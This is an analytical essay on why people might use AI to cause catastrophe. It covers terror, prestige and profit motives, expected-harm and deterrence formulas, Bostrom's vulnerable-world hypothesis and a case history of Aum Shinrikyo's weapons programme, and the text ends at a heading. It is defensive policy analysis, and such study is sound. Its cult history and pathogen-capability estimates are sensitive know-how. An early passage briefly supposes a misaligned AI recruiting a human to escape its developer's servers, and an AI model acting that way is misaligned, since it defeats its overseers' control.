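# Why people would use AI to cause a catastrophe: terror, prestige, profit and the effect of regulation

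## Actors, motives and kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass death or damage on a national or larger scale. The system might do the damage itself, or it might help someone plan an attack, write the software for one, or run a fraud against a million people at once. Security researchers call a person, group or state that might carry out such an attack a threat actor. The actor's motive is what it wants from the attack, and an incentive is anything that makes a course of action more or less attractive given that motive. For example, the prospect of a long prison sentence deters a thief far more than it deters someone who expects the world to end next year.

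The threshold for "catastrophic" is partly subjective. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets it at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A national threshold is much lower and includes, for example, a long blackout across one country. Almost every recorded attack falls short of both, so most of what we know about would-be mass killers comes from people who failed or did much less than they hoped.

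Misuse differs from other ways AI could do great harm because a person does the harm deliberately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. In a mistake nobody has bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line and burn it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. If an attacker had told the agent to overload the line, that would be misuse. Structural risks arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it escape its developer's servers, which would be both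 misuse and misalignment.

### What attackers want

Three motives cover most of the ground: terror, prestige and profit.

Terror means violence for a cause. In March 1995 five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says the cult aimed to bring about the end of the world.

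Some attackers want prestige. An intruder might, for example, knock out a city's payment system and then post proof under a well-known alias. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, calls this motive notoriety and observes that people who have it care little about staying hidden, which frees them to do extreme things. Governments, too, may seek a weapon partly for the status it confers.

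Profit is the easiest of the three motives to understand. For example, a gang infects a hospital's computers with ransomware, malicious software that locks files, and demands money to unlock them.

Another motive for states is military advantage, which does not fit well under terror, prestige or profit. A government may want a weapon simply because a rival has one.

Real actors have mixed motives. Casey's team began with four motives and hoped that each type of attacker would fall under one. They ended with ten, plus modifiers for secondary motives. Organised criminals, for instance, want money but also use attacks to establish dominance over competitors. The team was surprised by how far an organisation's aims can differ from those of the people in it. A group may be pursuing a cause, for example, while a specialist it employs is working for the money. Casey suspects that this is why earlier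 attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motive did badly.

Other lists used in computer security divide motives differently. STIX's *MotivationVocab 1.1*, part of a standard for exchanging information about threats, has eight varieties of ideological motive alone. VERIS, a scheme for recording security incidents, has a shorter list. Maroney, the head of a network technology firm, copied it to a standards mailing list. The three lists correspond roughly as follows.

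| Motive | Casey | STIX | VERIS, from Maroney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | Ideology | Ideological; political | Ideology or protest |
| Prestige | Notoriety | Ego | Fun, curiosity or pride |
| Profit | Personal financial gain; organisational gain | Financial or economic | Financial or personal gain |
| Military advantage | Organisational gain; dominance | Military | Espionage or competitive advantage |
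| No clear home | Disgruntlement; coercion; personal satisfaction | Opportunistic | Grudge; fear; convenience |

The bottom row is a gap, because someone with a grudge against an employer, or against everybody, may not be serving a cause, seeking an audience or trying to make money. Such people are hard to predict, and Casey says the same of disgruntled employees.

Intel left motive out of its original list of attacker traits because an attack for fame and an attack for money seemed to call for the same defence. It changed its mind when it found that motive narrows the set of likely targets. Criminals take what they can turn into cash, while fame-seekers ignore anything nobody will notice. Motive also affects patience, since an ideological spy may work quietly for years but a vandal loses interest.

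The supplier of an AI system can also enable an attack through carelessness, without intending any harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases a system with biological skills because it would speed up useful science. If a dozen teams could do the same, one team's release would expose everyone to the risk, even if the other eleven held back. The possible deaths are an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it, and what developers gain or lose by preventing such harms affects how hard they try.

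The problem is most serious with open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that such a release is irreversible. The developer of a hosted model can still close an account or tighten a filter after release. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year.

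### Pathways to mass harm

A pathway is the route from an actor's decision to the harm. Biological and chemical attack is the pathway that gets the most attention, usually under the heading of CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report adds that it is difficult to assess how far the physical obstacles still hold people back.

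Attacks on infrastructure target systems such as power, water, hospitals and payments, often through software. Bengio and colleagues have firmer evidence here, because criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is not yet known whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Mass extortion and fraud can cause a catastrophe even when each victim loses a modest sum, because the losses and the collateral damage add up. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical gang whose AI-built ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices and extracts 300 euros each from tens of millions of people, or billions of euros in total. The emergency fix then unintentionally disables millions more devices and knocks out heating and lighting systems around the world.

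State weapons programmes are slower and better funded. Hendrycks and colleagues count fifteen countries known to have developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, so the demand is real. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

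No pathway to catastrophe is exclusive to one motive. A cult might attack a power grid, and a gang might threaten to release a pathogen for money. Still, some motives fit certain pathways much better than others, and how attackers weigh drawbacks against benefits largely explains which.

### Attempts, successes and severity

A short formula keeps these ideas apart:

**Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

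Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of attempt rate, success rate and severity. The attempt rate is how often actors try a given kind of attack in a given period, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the amount of harm a successful attempt causes. Halving any one factor therefore halves the expected harm, and doubling two of them quadruples it.

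Since actors differ, it makes sense to multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for each kind of actor, and then add the results. In one invented case, extortionists make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in a tenth of them and do a million euros of damage each time, so the expected harm is 100 million euros a year. In another, a terrorist group makes one enormous attempt a decade, with a 2% chance of success, and would do 50 billion euros of damage, so the expected harm is also 100 million euros a year. An analyst could measure the extortion from a single year of police records. The terrorists would succeed only once every 500 years on average, so the estimate of their expected harm is only as accurate as the guess that they have a 2% chance of success.

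Motive mainly affects attempt rate and severity, because it determines whether an actor tries at all and how much harm they want to cause. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group living among sympathisers risks losing recruits and money if it kills indiscriminately. A cult that wants the world to end has neither of these reasons to limit the harm.

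AI capability mainly affects the success rate, by improving plans and supplying skills. It can also raise the attempt rate, because an attack that once looked hopeless may start to look feasible. Brundage and colleagues add that automation lets attackers stay anonymous and keep a psychological distance from their victims, which may make some people more willing to act. For near-term help with planning, Kempkey and colleagues rate a rise in attempts and a rise in successes each as "a realistic possibility". They rate a rise in severity as unlikely, since attackers still have to obtain materials, build what they planned and avoid the police. They raise all three ratings for more capable future systems. The ratings cover only their confidence that each factor will rise, not how much it will rise.

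The risk of terrorism using AI depends on both how many people are able to carry out an attack and how many of them want to, and a lot of arguments get the relation between the two wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and they take the chance of an engineered pandemic to be proportional to the number of people with the skills and access. On that view, AI assistants that multiply the number of capable people a hundredfold multiply the danger a hundredfold. That follows only if the newcomers are as inclined to mass murder as the 30,000, who have so far shown little sign of it. Nobody has good data on whether the newcomers would be more or less dangerous than the formula implies. They could be more dangerous, because years of scientific training probably screen out a fair number of angry and impatient people, and a chatbot would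 remove that screen.

### Uplift, deterrence and displacement

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it, so a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same tasks to two groups, one with an AI system and one with only the internet. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial of this kind in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices without them. Experts might have gained far less, so an uplift figure means little unless we know who was tested.

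What an actor does with that ability depends partly on the regulatory environment, meaning the laws, their enforcement and the private rules that an actor or a supplier of AI faces in a given place. Enforcement is especially important because a ransomware gang whose own government leaves it alone is in a permissive environment, even if the laws are strict where its victims live.

Such rules can discourage an attack by making a penalty likely or severe (deterrence by punishment) or by making the act difficult or unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). Punishment lowers only the attempt rate, and only among people who expect to be caught and mind the prospect. Denial lowers the success rate directly, and it also lowers the attempt rate if would-be attackers notice it. Brundage and colleagues expected that AI-enabled attackers would be difficult to identify and penalise, which would weaken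 deterrence by punishment. Shah and colleagues rely almost entirely on denial. They would guard the model against theft, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users.

Either method can lead to displacement, in which people switch to another target, method or place when one is made harder. A fraudster who loses an account with one AI company can open one with a competitor or download an open-weight model. The original measure still prevents some harm if the substitute is slower, less capable or easier to trace.

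### How existing taxonomies treat motive

Most published schemes for classifying AI risks offer little explanation of why people would use AI to cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues wrote the founding survey of malicious AI use after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They define malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and sort it by the kind of security under attack: digital, physical or political. They mention criminals, terrorists and authoritarian regimes, but do not classify malicious use by actor or motive. Hendrycks and colleagues make malicious use one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. They assume that some people will always have the worst intentions, and ask what AI would add.

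Chin scores risks on seven dimensions. One is intent, which is marked only as intentional or unintentional, so a doomsday cult and a ransomware gang get the same score. One of the older schemes Chin reviews does separate criminal from state weaponisation. Another dimension, reach, records whether harm spreads to outsiders. Chin marks CBRN attacks as "internalized", which is an odd label for an attack on commuters who had no dealings with the attacker or the AI company.

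Work on attackers also neglects motive. Zhang proposes six attributes for profiling them, all of which describe what an actor can do: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a model built from the actor, the target and the chain of events between them, with intent inferred from the actor and the chain. This inference is reasonable if each type of actor has one motive, but Casey's team found that some types have several.

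The omission is defensible because these schemes are largely for people who build and test AI systems. Developers can test whether a model helps a novice, but not how many novices want to kill. Legislators and police forces, however, have to consider the wish to attack as well as the ability.

### What the evidence can show

Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the formula. Case histories of terrorist groups and weapons programmes are the best source on motive and on why attempts failed, but there are few cases and nearly all predate modern AI. Records of cybercrime are plentiful and show how profit-seekers respond to prices and policing, but the crimes are far below the catastrophic threshold, so applying the records to anything larger needs justification.

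Reports of AI misuse show what people try when they have the tools, but they cover only what somebody noticed, and a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats incident statistics, tests of models and expert assessments as separate perspectives on risk. This is sensible because a rise in recorded incidents may reflect more attacks, more users or more attentive reporters.

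Experiments measure uplift, which affects an attacker's chance of success, but not how many people would attempt an attack outside the laboratory. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, also told Canadian legislators in 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Forecasts give numerical estimates for events that have never happened, and for catastrophic attacks there is seldom an outcome to check them against. Past policy changes come closest to a direct test of incentives, because we can see whether attackers responded when the rules changed. But other things tend to change in the same years, which weakens the evidence.

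## How an attacker's aims and costs should affect the choice of attack

The usual economic account of lawbreaking comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from using the same time and resources in some other way. On this view, criminals may want the same things as other people but face different costs and benefits.

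Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and Y is the income from the offence. The function U turns money into how much the offender values it. With probability p the offender ends up with the income minus the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it. Income here is "monetary plus psychic", so revenge or service to a cause can count towards it.

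If the offender values every dollar equally, the expression reduces to Y − pf. Attacks can fail, and they cost something to mount, so Y is itself the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. Substituting this gives a simplified version that is easier to work with:

**Value of an attempt = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of punishment × penalty) − cost**

The cost includes time as well as money because, as Becker later noted, criminals buy weapons and spend hours planning. Every term is the attacker's own estimate and may be badly wrong.

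In an invented example, an extortionist's attack costs $50,000, has a 0.3 chance of success and brings in $2 million if it succeeds. The chance of punishment is 0.05, and the penalty is as bad as losing $5 million. On average the extortionist gains $600,000, loses $250,000 to punishment and spends $50,000, so the attempt is worth $300,000. If better policing raises the chance of punishment to 0.15, the expected punishment rises to $750,000 and the attempt is worth −$200,000. The extortionist would break even if the chance of punishment were 0.11.

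Tripling the penalty would have the same effect in this calculation, but perhaps not in practice. Becker mentions a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and early studies of seven serious crimes across American states usually supported it. In his model, this can be true only if offenders like risk. A 15% chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $15 million both mean an average loss of $750,000, and only someone who likes risk would prefer the second. Severity may also deter less because few people think hard about the tenth year of a prison sentence.

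Someone may forgo an attack that has positive value because another option is worth more to them. If a simple invoice fraud is worth $400,000, our extortionist will commit the fraud instead. In Becker's model, the number of offences therefore depends on the punishment for the crime itself, the punishments for competing crimes, and legal earnings.

AI could raise an attacker's chance of success, cut the cost, and increase the gain by letting one person attack many victims at once. It could also lower the chance of punishment if it makes attackers harder to trace. Police and courts mainly affect the expected punishment, while safeguards on AI models affect the chance of success and the cost. In the example, halving the extortionist's chance of success reduces the value of the attempt to zero, even if the police do no better.

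### An attacker who disregards punishment

Some attackers expect to die in the attack, or regard prison as an honour. The punishment term drops out for them, so their choice depends only on success, value and cost. The numbers below are again invented, and the units are whatever the attacker cares about.

| Attack | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Cost | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
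| Mass-casualty | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Conventional | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mass-casualty, with success halved | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

At first the attacker prefers the mass-casualty attack, even though it has only a 2% chance of success. Longer prison sentences don't change that preference. Halving the chance of success, for example by making the materials harder to get, makes the attacker switch to the conventional attack. A drop to just below 1.8% would be enough, because at 1.8% the two attacks are equally attractive.

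This is both denial and displacement, and whether it is a good result depends on what we want to prevent. Suppose the attacker's values are proportional to deaths. Expected deaths then fall by only about a third, from 2 units to 1.3, even though the worse attack is twice as hard. But the worst outcome falls from 100 units to 2.6, which is most of what matters to anyone trying to prevent catastrophes. Researchers have measured displacement among real attackers, notably after airports began screening passengers.

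By the same arithmetic, if AI doubles the success rate of the mass-casualty attack, the attempt is worth 3.0, far more than the conventional attack. If AI instead raises the success rate of the conventional attack from 0.5 to 0.6, that attack is worth 1.06 and becomes the better choice. So we need to know which attacks AI helps with most, not just that it helps terrorists.

The prospect of punishment can even encourage an attacker who wants fame, because a trial brings publicity and a heavy sentence may add to the appeal. Making the attack likely to fail should be a better deterrent, at least if failure is embarrassing.

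### Why profit usually argues against uncontrollable harm

People who attack for money have good reasons to avoid harm they cannot control. They can gain no more than their victims can pay, but the penalty has no such limit. A gang that locks one company's files may attract a police cybercrime unit, whereas armies and intelligence services would look for a gang that killed a hundred thousand people, and few governments would dare to shelter it. An epidemic might also reach the gang's own families, and their money would buy little in a ruined economy.

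Suppose causing mass death raised the extortionist's chance of punishment to 0.5 and doubled the penalty to $10 million. The attempt would then be worth making only if the gain reached about $17 million, over eight times the original sum.

A pathway to catastrophe also has to be more attractive than the easiest ordinary crime available to the same people, and most aren't. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), for example, leaves money-seeking criminals off its list of main suspects for secretly tampering with AI models, because ransomware and data theft pay better for the effort.

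Extortion by threat is the most obvious exception. An extortionist who threatens to release a pathogen would much rather collect the money than release it. But the threat works only if the target believes that the extortionist can carry it out and that paying will prevent it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that extremists value pandemic agents for coercion, but that data about a new virus are easy to fake, so a target has little reason to believe the threat. The extortionist could answer that doubt with a small demonstration, but a demonstration may not stay small if the pathogen spreads by itself.

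Hired services are another exception, because a seller who wants only money can contribute to somebody else's terrorism. A specialist who sells tools or skills collects a fee whether or not the buyer's attack succeeds. Deaths from the attack matter to the seller only if they make arrest more likely or the sentence longer, and a seller who doesn't ask what the buyer wants may not consider them at all.

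Some attackers may cause a catastrophe through recklessness. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and an attacker who wants money from a few thousand victims may have no way of stopping it there. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI might help attackers build data-damaging worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which spread across many countries in 2017. The wider damage falls on other people, so a reckless attacker doesn't take it into account. Fear of prison should in principle deter such attackers, but only if they foresee what their program will do.

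### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what happens to a civilisation when a great many people, rather than a single attacker, have this choice. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck.

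Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, hundreds of times the several million deaths that Chin uses as the threshold for a catastrophe. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident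 that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they differ in whose motives do the damage.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Whose motives matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | A few people with very unusual aims |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using destructive power | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Governments with ordinary aims |
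| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts | A much worse version of global warming | The general public |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody's, since it is an accident |

Type 2a does not require fanatics, because fear of a rival is enough reason for a fairly normal government to strike if whoever strikes first survives and the other side does not. Competition between AI developers can have a similar structure, where each company takes risks because the others might do the same.

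Terrorism belongs under Bostrom's Type 1, where the easier an attack is, the less damage each one must do to endanger civilisation. Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device after a year's work. That might not endanger civilisation, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent that kills billions as quickly, a single success would endanger it.

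Bostrom calls the people who would use such a technology the apocalyptic residual, the few who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He expects them to include people with ideological hatreds, grievances, delusions or a wish to see what would happen. Attackers with grievances don't fit well under terror, prestige or profit. Bostrom also mentions extortion plots, which seem out of place in this group because an extortionist usually has something to lose.

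Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. In his GCSP paper, Esvelt similarly thinks that deterrence can work on governments and, to some extent, on extremists seeking concessions, but not on "zealots", whose goal is the deaths themselves.

Bostrom suggests that halving the residual, the number of people willing to cause such devastation, would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastation might take one willing person or a thousand, and he spreads the probability fairly evenly over the powers of ten. Halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, that averts disaster in roughly 5% to 10% of the possible cases.

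Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need surveillance good enough to intercept people while they prepare. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone, with AI monitoring the recordings, and calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1% of world output. He deliberately says very little about the drawbacks, which are severe because a government that could watch everybody would itself be a danger. He is more optimistic about the early years of a technology, when it may still need special equipment and expertise. Screening the few people with access could then reduce the risk noticeably, and might allow time to develop other defences.

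### The effect of numbers

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual. If a share s of capable people is willing, and N people are capable, the chance that at least one capable person is willing is

1 − (1 − s)^N

This treats people as independent of one another. The table gives the results for one willing person in a million and for one in two million.

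| Capable people | Average number willing, at one in a million | Chance of at least one, at one in a million | Chance of at least one, at one in two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 30 million | 30 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the number of capable people grows from 30,000 to 3 million, the average number of willing people among them grows a hundredfold. The chance that at least one is willing grows only about thirtyfold, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For the same reason, reducing willingness is most effective early on, when few people are capable. Halving the willing share halves the risk when 30,000 people are capable, but makes almost no difference when 30 million are.

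A willing and capable person may still fail to cause a catastrophe. If three such people each made one attempt, with the 2% chance of success from the earlier example, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 6%.

Both inputs are very uncertain. The figure of 30,000 that Hendrycks and colleagues cite comes from *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview Esvelt gave to the magazine *Asterisk*. He was estimating how many people could assemble an influenza virus, which is a narrower skill than creating a new pathogen, and he added that nobody yet knew of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. A year before his Geneva paper, Esvelt (2021) gave a US House of Representatives committee a figure of over 5,000 for people with doctorates. He started with two million doctorates in relevant fields over thirty years, then assumed that one in twenty had the right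 laboratory training and that one in twenty of those was good enough. If both fractions were one in fifty, the answer would be 800. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' estimates for the United States alone, ranging from tens of thousands of people to fewer than a hundred once expertise is taken into account.

The evidence on willingness is weaker still. In his Geneva paper, Esvelt estimates that more than 1,000 zealots are interested in pandemic agents. If the number were exactly 1,000, that would be about one person in eight million, and the chance of finding at least one willing person among 3 million capable people would be 31% instead of 95%. In the interview, he estimates a 0.5% to 3% chance per year that someone would release a virus once scientists had identified it as capable of causing a pandemic. He admits that this is hard to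 judge, because he knows of only one person in history, Aum Shinrikyo's virologist Seiichi Endo, who would definitely have done it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) combines case histories, expert judgement and base rates to estimate the risk of attack from the number of capable people. This method is sounder than multiplying that number by a single assumed share.

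### Skill and the wish to kill

The lottery calculation assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to be willing to attack, but the historical record suggests they have been less likely. Second Thoughts counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, although many people had relevant training throughout that period.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Anyone able to release a plague probably has the discipline to get through years of training, as well as a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters. They became famous partly because they were so unusual.

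Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with the idea that skilled people are less inclined to violence. Amodei replies that this is a selection effect. If an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if skilled people are less violent on the whole. This is consistent with a study of Bengali independence activists that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes in a review of research for Forest's *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (2012). The violent activists were better educated than the general population, but less educated and less wealthy than the non-violent ones.

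If Amodei is right, we can infer little from the experts' good record about the newcomers AI would add to them. Suppose that one expert in ten million is willing to attack, and one newcomer in a million. Among thirty thousand experts, the chance of at least one willing person would be 0.3%, so decades without an attack would be no surprise. Among three million newcomers, the chance would be 95%.

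Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who have a useful tool may not be inclined to use it. An attack that takes months of careful work demands more patience than most disturbed people have. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. If only one willing newcomer in ten would finish the work, the 95% in the example falls to 26%. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he expects a serious risk over a few years and millions of people.

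He may be underrating the objection, since AI that gives people skill doesn't necessarily make them persistent. But the protection lasts only while few people are willing to attack, and that share might rise because murderers copy one another. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings then became more common, without any change in technology to explain it. Bostrom likewise expects the first destruction of a city to make others think of doing the same. Copying also means that attacks can't be assumed to be independent. They would come in clusters, separated by long quiet periods from which we could infer little about what follows.

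People who already want to kill can acquire the skill to do it. Esvelt wonders whether a present-day Kaczynski would study virology. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than most of us think. If so, few people have both the wish and the skill partly because the training takes so long, and an AI tutor would shorten it.

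### Whether fanatics choose rationally

Someone can want a terrible thing and still be sensible about how to get it. This is the usual reply to the common objection that it makes no sense to work out what an attack is worth to fanatics, because they are not rational. Becker's model takes people's wants as given, and he says it doesn't require them to have perfect knowledge or calculate very quickly.

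Shapiro finds a good deal of evidence that aims and costs affect how terrorist groups attack. Research on Israel shows that groups send their more skilled operatives against harder targets. The supply of these operatives also varies with the economy, as we would expect if people are less willing to take part when they have better opportunities. Groups with little money have reason to begin with attacks they can pay for out of current income, and to wait until they are richer to attempt large, risky operations. Some groups also find spectacular violence more attractive because they have to impress foreign sponsors who cannot see how hard they are fighting.

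But terrorist groups repeatedly damage their own cause. Shapiro gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the clearest case of a deliberate calculation that proved wrong. In other cases leaders could not control their members, as when al-Qaeda in Iraq used extensive public violence against other Sunni organisations. In the same issue, Max Abrahms and Karolina Lula examine why terrorists overestimate their odds of victory.

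Denial may not push an overconfident attacker towards a different attack. In the earlier example, denial halved the mass-casualty plan's chance of success to 0.01. If the attacker still believes the chance is 0.04, they value the attempt at 3.0 and go ahead with it instead of switching to the conventional attack. The attempt fails 99 times in 100, and expected deaths are 1 unit, compared with 1.3 units from a realistic attacker who switches. The small chance of a catastrophe remains, however.

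We could defend the model against any counterexample by saying that whatever the attacker did must have brought enough psychic income to justify it. But the model would then make no predictions, because it would fit any behaviour. To test it, we have to establish beforehand what the attackers want, then see whether their behaviour changes when an attack becomes harder, more expensive or more likely to fail.

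Most of Shapiro's evidence concerns organised groups, which have budgets, specialists and some experience of what works. Lone attackers have no colleagues to talk them out of a bad plan, and Amodei describes most of them as disturbed and almost by definition unpredictable. The model is therefore least reliable for lone attackers, whose behaviour would be especially useful to predict because AI might increase their abilities the most.

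## Terror: case histories and statistics of groups that sought weapons of mass destruction

Terrorist groups have seldom tried to get weapons of mass destruction, and most of what we know about why some do comes from a few cases. Aum Shinrikyo is the best documented. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the cult's decisions partly from long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row.

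### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. Bleek traces the last step to the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin. He had learned of it while planning a murder, when he asked them which poison was the most potent.

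Aum had ample money to pursue weapons. New members gave the cult everything they owned, and it also sold books, yoga lessons and computer services. Its wealth grew from ¥430 million in 1989 to ¥100 billion (roughly a billion US dollars) in 1995, according to police estimates in the news article *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*.

The law also helped Aum. In August 1989 Tokyo's government registered it as a religious corporation. Japan's law on such bodies was written after the Second World War by legislators who had the suppression of religious groups in the 1930s in mind, and it barred officials from interfering in a registered group's religious activities and doctrine. Officials read this so broadly that it covered most of what a group did, including its businesses. The police could still investigate crimes, but they were very reluctant to.

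That November, cult members murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Investigators found an Aum badge in the lawyer's home but arrested nobody. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the cult's crimes back almost to the date of its registration.

In 1990 Aum members drove trucks around Tokyo and sprayed what they hoped was toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. One senior member recalls that Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological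 facilities. It returned to biological weapons in 1992, and Bleek finds no better explanation for the timing than Asahara's whims.

The dismantling shows that policing can deter even zealots if they expect it to stop them before they finish. No penalty seems able to deter a group like Aum, but a raid would have wrecked its plan, so the cult stopped work for over a year to avoid one. It also chose not to order microbes from legitimate collections, apparently because the police might have traced the purchase after an attack.

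The threat of a police raid can also provoke a group to attack sooner. Fear of a raid had delayed Aum's programme in 1990, when the cult had no weapon worth using. By March 1995 it had one that worked, and Japanese courts later found that Asahara ordered the subway attack that month to head off another raid.

The police missed a good chance to investigate Aum in 1993, when the cult sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in a residential neighbourhood. The bacteria were probably a harmless vaccine strain, but neighbours complained of the smell and of a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek thinks that getting away with earlier crimes emboldened the cult, and that responding firmly to a group's smaller offences may prevent larger ones.

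Aum turned to chemical weapons because its biological ones kept failing. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts the subway attack as Aum's third release of the nerve agent sarin within a year. In March 1994 the group tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. In June it killed seven people in Matsumoto. To explain the biological failures, Asahara had meanwhile decided that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

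### The Rajneeshees

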